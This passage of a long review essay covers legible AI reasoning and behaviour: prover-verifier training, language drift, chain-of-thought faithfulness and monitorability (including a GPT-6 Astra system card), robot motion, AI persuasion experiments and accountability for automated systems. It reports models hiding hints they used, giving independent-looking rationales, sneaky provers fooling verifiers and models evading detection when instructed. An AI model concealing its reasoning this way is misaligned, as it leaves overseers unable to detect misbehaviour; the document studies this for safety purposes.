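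$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

The last line probably contributes most to legibility. A helpful prover loses a point if the verifier finds its solution unconvincing, whether or not the answer is right. In each new round, the researchers trained a verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including sneaky ones, so that old tricks stopped working.

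Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and with fewer mistakes. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as before training and were right much more often. But the model rewarded only for correct answers was still more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The researchers were surprised that the method worked on people at all, because only a small model, the verifier, had judged the solutions during training. Verifiers with about a thousandth of the computing power of the prover, the model that wrote the solutions, worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions remained hard for people to read. Better tuning might have changed some of this, but it makes sense that the verifier should be weaker than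 the prover and still have some competence in the subject.

The contractors also seemed to miss more of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. If this result holds, text written to fool a small model also fools people, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The whole study used one set of fairly standard problems with known answers, so it provides little evidence about fields where nobody has an answer key.

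Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model reason however it likes and having a second turn its work into a readable proof. This would suit a person who only wants to check the answer, but she would not learn how the first model reasoned, because a valid proof need not resemble the calculation that found the result. Dix's comparison with a judge's written judgment has the same weakness.

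### Drifting away from English

Developers now train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers, as Kirchner and colleagues did in their first experiment. This reward does not require the text before the answer to be readable. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reviews evidence that this text can become hard to read. In 2025 Jose found that leading reasoning models sometimes write nonsensical passages in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning. Removing these passages considerably reduced the models' performance, so the passages appear to help the models even though people cannot follow them. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 and found fragments such as "Ear illusions" among its plans for writing code. An early model from the Chinese company DeepSeek mixed English with Chinese. When its developers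 penalised the mixing, the text became easier to read but the model performed worse.

Sullivan and Koller argue that this kind of cost is unavoidable. They define a model's language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = E_x\left[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a question $x$, $\pi$ is the model's distribution, and $D_{KL}$ measures how badly $\pi$ predicts $P$. They prove that drift has an upper limit when a model learns by imitating written examples, but not when training rewards only the answer. They also prove that capping drift caps reward, and conclude that developers at the frontier cannot make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance.

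The proof is less alarming than the conclusion, because $P$ includes people's wrong answers. Suppose people get a question right 60% of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do except that it produces the correct solutions with probability $q$. Its drift is then

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{q} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{1-q}$$

This is 0 when $q$ is 0.6, about 1.2 when $q$ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. Yet every sentence the model writes could have come from a person. The theorem shows that a model with a perfect score must stop making human mistakes, but not that it must stop writing readable English.

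Sullivan and Koller answer part of this objection. They say that if a model kept to human reasoning on problems that people cannot solve, it would write wrong arguments followed by right answers, so its words would have changed their meaning. But it could also write sound arguments that people seldom think of yet can follow when they see them, as the grandmasters followed AlphaZero's chess plans. The paper includes no experiment on the third theorem.

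Sullivan and Koller tested whether rewarding answers produces more drift than imitation. They trained three small models on school maths both ways. Then they cut each piece of reasoning short and asked other small models to guess the final answer from what remained, without seeing the question.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After rewarding answers | After imitation | Difference in legibility |
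|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

(A negative difference means that rewarding answers left the text harder to follow than imitation did.) Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and rewarding answers left its text as legible as imitation did. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve them, and their text became less legible. Sullivan and Koller think drift is a side effect of learning to do something new, which would make it worst in the most advanced models. The results fit this explanation, but they come from only three models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and no human readers judged the text.

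In the same study, copies of Llama or Gemma from separate training runs had more trouble following one another's text after training with rewards than after training by imitation. If this holds for larger models, a developer could not rely on a separately trained copy of a model to read text that people no longer can.

### Readable text can leave out the reason

A chain of thought can be easy to read and still misreport why the model gave its answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C with the note, the note probably influenced it, and a truthful chain of thought would mention it. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) calls a response unfaithful when the model adopts the hint without mentioning it.

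Chen and others at Anthropic ran tests like these in 2025. According to *TRACE* (2026), they found that reasoning models revealed the hints they had exploited less than half the time. Later measurements are higher but unreliable. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time according to one automatic judge and 82.6% according to another. The judges differed by 43 percentage points on hints that tested whether the model was simply agreeing with the user. Whether models met a requirement to acknowledge at least 75% of hints would therefore depend on the judge. The ranking of the models hardly changed between judges, so such tests are more useful for comparing models than for certifying one.

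*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers inserted a reason into the model's chain of thought, for instance that it should leave Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. They found that the model would not admit to the reason afterward.

Written reasoning can also have gaps without any deception. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a coherent text may skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility separately from coverage, which is how much of the necessary reasoning is in the text.

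A developer who wants readable reasoning could have a grader score the chain of thought for clarity during training. But the grader would probably also reward text with nothing suspicious in it, and the model could score well by leaving things out while behaving as before. Korbak and colleagues warn that training the text directly may make it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning. For this reason, OpenAI tries to keep automated graders from scoring the chain of thought, but they accidentally did so in some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

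### What researchers asked of developers

Korbak and colleagues asked for standard tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought. They wanted developers to publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and to consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer who wanted to use an architecture that reasons in vectors would weigh the loss of monitorability and record the decision. Korbak and colleagues did not ask developers to promise that reasoning would stay readable, and they would let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in the model's behaviour.

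They made no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users. Users who saw it could report problems, but companies might then feel pressure to train models to write reasoning that looks safe.

OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests for other developers to use and added results to the system cards of older models. Its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that models that reason for longer are usually easier to monitor, and that training with rewards did not seem to make them meaningfully harder to monitor at the scale then in use. In March 2026 the company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. A model that cannot control its reasoning text would have trouble hiding anything in it.

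### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this statement. Astra does a task, and a second model answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint affected Astra's answer.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, sometimes almost nothing. When its reasoning was as long as Sol's, the gap mostly closed. The gap remained in tests of destructive actions and in some health questions. In those cases, information the testers had added changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave "an independent-looking rationale" that did not mention that information. Rudin found the same fault in explanations produced after the fact, but here it appeared in the model's own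 reasoning.

Shorter reasoning also weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any. The system card cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that these tasks may take a person about ten times as long as the ones earlier models could do this way. A monitor would still see the reasoning on the hardest tasks, but more of what the model can do no longer requires written reasoning.

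Astra also has more control than Sol over how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI told the models to reason in a particular form, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, apparently on tasks it could do without written reasoning.

The cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning is in dispute. Kahn reports that OpenAI used a looped design in part of the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and an author of the 2025 paper, criticised the reporting as alarmist, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expects monitoring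 to get harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to architecture. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that the design does not explain Astra's greater control, and "fairly confident" that graders did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text. These are the company's judgements of its own model, and Pachocki had not yet published the details of the architecture when Kahn wrote.

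OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds other ways to show that its models behave well in new situations. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, says that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely be unable to do the job developers now give it.

### Whether readable reasoning is worth its price

Supporters of accepting trade-offs to keep reasoning readable can point to July 2026, when several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. The alternatives are also immature. Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that reading a network's internal activity directly would need further breakthroughs before supervisors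 could depend on it.

Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies copying its design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and another author of the 2025 paper, wants an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". A standard seems better than relying on each company's restraint, because a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable could lose business to one that does not.

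However, cutting computing costs by half or more would matter a great deal to developers and their customers. Korbak and colleagues also concede that monitoring can create a false sense of safety, because harmless-looking text is not strong evidence that a model is harmless. They add that committing firmly to today's chains of thought could rule out training methods that would make models reason more safely.

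OpenAI goes further and says nothing can substitute for a model that behaves well in the first place. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra usually behaves better than Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But flags come from some form of monitoring, so a model that is harder to monitor might receive fewer without behaving any better.

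It is uncertain how much developers give up by requiring readable reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy on school maths, but think they may have overstated it. OpenAI's December 2025 study describes a different trade-off. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power to run. This "monitorability tax" is easier to accept than a loss of ability, because a hospital or a bank could choose to use the extra computing power only for some tasks.

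Developers should probably pay the extra cost of readable reasoning when a model acts on its own in systems where a mistake would do harm before anyone noticed. The case is much weaker when people can check the result directly, as they can with a predicted protein shape. The cost is justified only if tests show that the text contains the model's real reasons, because fluent text that omits them may lead a supervisor to check less.

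Developers would also do better to limit how much a model can work out between one written token and the next than to grade its written reasoning. Such a limit would make the model write more down without rewarding it for looking innocent. It would require tests of how hard a task a model can do without writing anything, which Korbak and colleagues have already proposed. Judging by Astra, that level of difficulty can rise a long way in a single generation, so developers would have to repeat the tests for every new model.

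## How people read and respond to a machine's social behaviour

An investigator may have time to read a model's written reasoning, but a nurse who meets a delivery robot in a corridor can judge it only by its behaviour. She will interpret that behaviour within seconds, using the same social habits she uses with people, and she cannot easily suppress them. Designers therefore have to allow for these habits, just as they have to allow for people's limited working memory.

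### Habits that carry over to machines

Kamewari and colleagues found in 2005 that babies of six and a half months already treat a humanoid robot's movements as having a goal. Adults are polite even to computers. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford had people work with a computer and then rate how well it had done. People rated it more favourably when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they would soften a criticism to someone's face. They knew it was a machine and denied having been polite to it.

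Later experiments found similar habits with chatbots, voice assistants and service robots, according to the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026). Researchers call this anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as intentions, feelings or understanding to something that isn't human. Designers encourage it when they give a system a name, a voice or a face, or have it say "I".

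People do not treat machines exactly as they treat each other. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people felt less gratitude, anger and pride towards machines, shared less with them, and judged their mistakes more harshly. Small groups were more likely to bully a robot than people on their own were. Yet people tend to trust an algorithm's advice more than another person's, so a machine can have a lot of influence over someone who feels few obligations towards it.

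Designers can make a system's behaviour understandable to people with these habits and ensure that the system does not exploit them.

### Movement that reveals its goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines two properties that make a robot's motion understandable, which engineers had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

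Moving predictably and showing a goal early conflict when a robot could have more than one goal. Suppose it is about to pick up the right-hand one of two bottles that stand close together. Reaching straight for it is the most predictable movement, but at first this looks much like a reach for the other bottle. If the robot swings its hand out to the right, a person across the table can tell sooner which bottle it will pick up and which one she can take.

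Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics in full. They assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently, and write $C[\xi]$ for the cost of a path $\xi$, for example its length. The predictability score is $\exp(-C[\xi])$, so it is highest for the cheapest path. An observer who has seen the hand move from its start $S$ to a point $Q$ gives each possible goal $G$ the probability

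$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

Here $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, and $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. The fraction compares going to $G$ by way of the path so far with going there directly. A goal becomes less likely as the hand makes a bigger detour from it. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement:

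$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger near the start, because an early clue is more useful than a late one.

Suppose the bottles stand 40 cm in front of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. Each 5 cm of travel costs one unit, and the observer at first thinks the hand is equally likely to reach for either bottle. The table shows what the observer should think once the hand has moved 10 cm forward and various distances to the right.

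| Distance to the right | Length of whole path | Probability of right-hand bottle |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm (straight reach) | 41 cm | 58% |
| 10 cm | 44 cm | 77% |
| 30 cm | 68 cm | 94% |

A detour of 3 cm makes the goal much clearer. The last row shows a flaw in the formula, which includes only the two bottles as possible goals and so gives higher scores to ever wider swings. A real observer would start to think that the robot was faulty or reaching for something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore added a limit, $C[\xi] \leq \beta$, and looked for the right value of $\beta$ by testing people.

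### What observers made of the movements

Dragan and Srinivasa first tested the basic distinction on 432 Americans recruited online, using videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a person whose head was cropped out to hide the eyes. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. The average score for speed and accuracy was 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the predictable ones, against 2.5 for guessing. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

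Other participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated how well the video matched it. The straight path matched better by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but not for HERB. (The paper claims the same advantage for the human arm, but the printed p-value of 0.28 does not support this and may be a misprint.) The researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach and got five different answers. One person expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to push against the second object for support. The formula depends on what observers regard as efficient, and they may not agree about an unfamiliar robot.

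A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied $\beta$ for the dot. Legibility improved until $\beta$ reached 40, but not beyond that. The researchers also showed 90 people only the first half of the movement. At 320, viewers were less confident of the goal than at 40 and much more inclined to think that the dot was going to neither target. The figure of 40 could almost serve as a permitted value in a design specification, but it applies to a dot on a screen in a slowed-down video. A factory would have to measure it again for its own robots and staff.

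### Planning around what a person believes

When a task takes longer than a quick reach across a table, people may misread a robot because they are wrong about its circumstances. Suppose a hospital robot takes a longer route because cleaners have closed a corridor. A nurse who has not heard about the closure will think the robot is lost.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes planning programs for such cases. Each program keeps a model of the task and a model of what the person believes about the robot. The robot can then either do what the nurse expects or correct her beliefs. To correct them, the program looks for the smallest change that would make its plan look sensible to her, which in this case is learning that the corridor is closed. This suits a small working memory because it leaves out what she already knows, but it works only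 if the program's model of her knowledge is correct.

The same method can produce lies, because a program that can work out which belief would make its plan look sensible can give people that belief whether or not it is true. Sreedharan and colleagues devote a chapter to obfuscation and deception. A robot that deceived nurses well would pass a test that checked only whether they found its behaviour sensible.

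Gweon, Fan and Kim want machines to model people's minds, and they are interested in how teachers do this. Their paper, as Bundy and colleagues summarise it, describes how a teacher has to infer what a learner already knows to choose what to say or show next. Children develop this kind of social intelligence early, but engineers have found it hard to reproduce.

### Agreements nobody has discussed

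People also expect each other to keep unspoken agreements. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, imagines a woman at a crowded conference who sees a colleague arrive. She points to her name badge and then across the room, and the colleague understands that the registration desk is over there. If the room were empty and the desk in plain view, the same gesture would look like an officious order to register. A colleague who has already registered needs to show it, perhaps by holding up her conference pack, because doing nothing would seem rude.

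Chater explains this by virtual bargaining, in which each person works out, not necessarily consciously, what the two of them would agree to if they could talk, and acts accordingly. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes people behaving as if they had negotiated. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, tested the theory with a variation on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. People's choices fitted the theory well, but did not fit the standard prediction from game theory, the Nash equilibrium, in which each player makes the best reply to the other's choice.

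People are very good at changing the meaning of a signal to suit the situation, without discussing it. *Representational change is integral to reasoning* (Bundy and Li, 2023) describes a game with three boxes that each contain either bananas or scorpions. One player can see inside and may mark a single box, while the other knows only how many boxes of each kind there are. If one box has bananas, a mark on it naturally means "open this". If two have bananas, it is more useful to mark the box with scorpions, so the mark should mean "avoid this". A warning light with one fixed meaning is easier to test, but people may read it differently when the situation changes.

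Virtual bargaining is still too incomplete a theory to build a system from. Chater says it needs a deeper theory of bargaining than game theory provides, and an account of how people with conflicting interests arrive at the same imagined deal. The imagined deal may also be unfair. In an example from *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, a gangster and his sidekick walk up to a restaurant table, and both know without speaking that the gangster gets the best seat. A shop's chatbot that correctly simulated a bargain between the shop and a customer might similarly favour the shop.

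Chater also argued that language models do not try to communicate at all. Part of his evidence was that GPT-3, a model from 2020, had answered that the sun has one eye. Newer models rarely make such mistakes, so this evidence is weaker now. His broader claim is harder to test, because a model could produce the right words for a situation whether or not it was trying to communicate.

### Holding AI to the standard of a reasonable person

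American judges and juries often ask what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, a standard that relies on shared expectations nobody has written down in full. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, wants researchers to build AI systems to meet this standard and test them against it. She argues that the kinds of mistakes a system makes matter as well as how many it makes, because people can work around a mistake they understand.

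A poor record does not lower the standard. In an English case of 1837, a man built a haystack on the edge of his land despite his neighbour's repeated warnings that it was a fire hazard. The haystack caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property, and the court rejected the man's defence that he was not intelligent enough to have foreseen it. Rane argues that developers likewise cannot excuse the harm an AI system does by saying that such systems are known to be erratic.

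The law also protects people who take words at face value. In 1907 an American court heard the case of an employee who had threatened to leave unless he got a contract for the next year. The company's president told him to "go ahead, you're all right", and later said that he had promised nothing. The court held the company to the promise that a reasonable person would have heard. A Canadian tribunal ruled similarly in 2024, when it made an airline liable for false information from its chatbot. The customer was entitled to read the chatbot's words as he would read an employee's.

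Rane exempts systems that play Go or predict protein shapes from the need to be reasonable, as long as they stay confined to those tasks, because their value lies in finding what people would not. In policing and criminal justice, she considers reasonable human behaviour only a minimum and says ordinary people must be able to understand and challenge the system. She also warns that what is reasonable depends on the place. A program built in an American laboratory to spot poachers from the air might flag an African farmer who is shooting a predator to protect his livestock.

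Her proposal is hard to turn into a specification because courts have deliberately avoided numbers. A Nevada judge once told a jury that proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of ten, and the state's Supreme Court overturned the result because the concept is "inherently qualitative". A developer could ask a panel whether a system's actions seem reasonable and require a certain share to agree. But Rane points out that the reasonable person isn't the average person, who occasionally texts while driving, so a panel might approve of behaviour that a court would condemn.

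### Persuasion beyond human speed

The best measurements of how far a machine can take advantage of people in conversation come from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June and since extended, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The researchers published their analysis plans in advance. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group discussed a neutral topic instead.

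| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them used a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. It showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the AI's was still 4.1 points higher.

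The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a human debater. It normally wrote 294 words at a time and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With these limits, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more.

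One reason may be that people read and think at a limited speed. At about 240 words a minute, a reader needs over a minute to read one of the AI's normal messages, and the next arrives as soon as she replies. With a debater, she reads for 14 seconds and then has a minute and a half to think of objections. However, the researchers changed message length and reply speed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

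Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with how much of what it said was false. Telling people to be careful is therefore unlikely to protect them.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to take part in long conversations, which few voters or donors would do.

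These results support limiting the length and speed of messages from a system that is trying to persuade someone. Few people would want the same limit on a system that helps them with a tax form, so a rule would have to define persuasion. That is difficult when a helpful answer also changes minds. Anyone running a covert campaign would ignore such a rule unless the developer had built the limit into the model.

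### Warmth and emotional reliance

The AI's advantage in those experiments seems to come mostly from information, but many commercial systems also offer company. *From robots to chatbots*, a 2025 review, reports that a system's social cues can produce emotional responses and bonds with users, and make the system more effective in teaching, health care and companionship. In a survey included in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a third of British adults had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and about one in 25 did so daily.

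It is less clear that human-like cues cause people to rely on a system too much. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI, led by Cathy Mengying Fang, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The researchers did assign the voices, which seemed slightly better for people than text at first, though the benefit shrank among heavy users. These results are weak support for a ban on human-like voices, though four weeks is a short time to form an attachment.

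Systems may also learn to recognise their users' feelings. In another of the papers that Bundy and colleagues introduce, Houlihan and colleagues built a model that predicts which of 20 emotions people will attribute to players in a high-stakes game. The model does this by inferring what the players want, including a good reputation. A companion program with this ability could detect that a user was upset and suggest that he call a friend, or it could use his distress to keep him talking.

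### Rules on disclosure and human-like services

Several governments already regulate this. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act also bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools, as well as manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Both laws apply something like Rane's standard, but to what the user believes.

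China regulates human-likeness directly, through rules on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as the date approached. A draft that the Chinese internet regulator published in December 2025 told providers not to design services to replace social contact or encourage dependence, and required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. An inspector can check for a reminder after two hours or after three, the figure another government chose, but the difference suggests that neither government had a measured threshold to work from.

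Whether disclosure protects people seems to depend on what the system is doing. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and others in which people played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with a bot or another person, and were either told the truth or misled about which it was. Bots won more cooperation than people did, but lost this advantage when players knew they were playing with a bot. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on persuasion in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. On this evidence, disclosure can discourage cooperation that would have benefited both sides and still leave people open to persuasion. Disclosure may be worth requiring anyway, because people have an interest in knowing whom they are talking to, but it is a poor substitute for limits on what the system does.

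### Human-like behaviour and misplaced trust

People find a system that behaves like a person easier to understand because they can use their existing social habits. They are also more likely to assume it has abilities and loyalties that it may lack. Yasseri and colleagues report that human-like design affects how warm, competent and trustworthy a system seems, although a friendly voice does not make its answers more accurate. This effect on trust adds to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

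The experiments suggest that a machine can seem more human without being more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but it persuaded them less. A human appearance also had a drawback in the videos of reaching, where exaggerated movements helped viewers less with the human arm than with HERB or the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa think this is because people lose confidence as soon as a human moves a little oddly. A robot that looks human may therefore have less freedom to exaggerate its movements.

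Designers could keep the cues that carry information about the system and drop the rest. The swing of a robot's arm is informative because it changes with the robot's goal. Clippy, the animated paper clip in old versions of Microsoft Office, kept the same smug smile even when things were going badly, and Sreedharan and colleagues mention this as one suggested reason for its failure. A researcher could test a cue by removing it and seeing whether people become worse at predicting the system or only like it less. Even an informative cue needs checking against what the system does next, since a robot could swing its arm to the right and then take the bottle on the left.

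The right balance will probably differ between countries. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people in Japan and the United States play games of trust and cooperation with humans and with AI (*Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies across Countries*, 2025). The American participants exploited the AI much more than they exploited people, while the Japanese participants treated the two about equally. Most of the figures on legible movement and persuasion come from Americans and Britons, so a company in Osaka would have to test its own users before relying on those figures.

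## Accountability and what one supervisor can oversee

The nurse who meets a delivery robot only has to get out of its way, but a supervisor at the hospital has to answer for what it does. It is unfair to hold her responsible if she could not have understood the robot or stopped it in time. Supporters of building machines to human limits therefore conclude that a system with a responsible supervisor should make no more decisions than she can follow, and make them slowly enough for her to intervene.

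The conclusion assumes that the supervisor is the right person to hold accountable. If a system makes decisions faster than she can review them, the hospital can slow it down or give her fewer decisions to oversee, but it can also leave the system unchanged and make someone else responsible.

### The responsibility gap

The philosophical case begins with *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which holds that people are responsible only for what they control. Control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between suitable actions. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that sets out what the machine will do. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

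A machine that keeps learning breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and the operator did nothing wrong. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

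Matthias adds that supervision can fail even when the machine does not learn. A person cannot oversee a machine that has better information than she does, or one that handles too many variables too quickly, such as the controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. Sometimes the obstacle is money. He gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Many AI systems today present the same problem, since organisations often buy them to save the human attention that oversight would require.

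The gap seems narrower than Matthias suggests. The manufacturer could not have known that its lift would strand this executive, but it knew that a lift learning by trial and error would make some errors. A dog's owner can be responsible for a bite she did not foresee, because she chose to keep a dog. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. So even when nobody can be held responsible for a particular decision a machine makes, someone can still be responsible for choosing to use it.

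### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, people usually find someone to blame after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that they often blame the person closest to the machine, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

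One of her cases is Three Mile Island. The operators made the accident worse, but the control room had no gauge that directly showed the level of the cooling water. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also put up with clogged filters for weeks. Two weeks after the accident, a newspaper blamed it "primarily on human error" in a headline.

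In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor because of icing, but this plane still had the old ones.

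Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the victim, a woman pushing a bicycle, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic brakes that came with the car. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Federal investigators concluded that the driver had been distracted by her phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency this kind of work produces. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

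She was inattentive, so the blame was not entirely misplaced. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that rarely required intervention. Elish works from a few famous accidents, so she does not show how often blame falls on the wrong person. She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months on the causes, and the technicians had had no way to see that anything was wrong.

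### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) tried to say what kind of control would make responsibility fair, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They were writing for the debate on autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control but not on what the word meant. They proposed two conditions:

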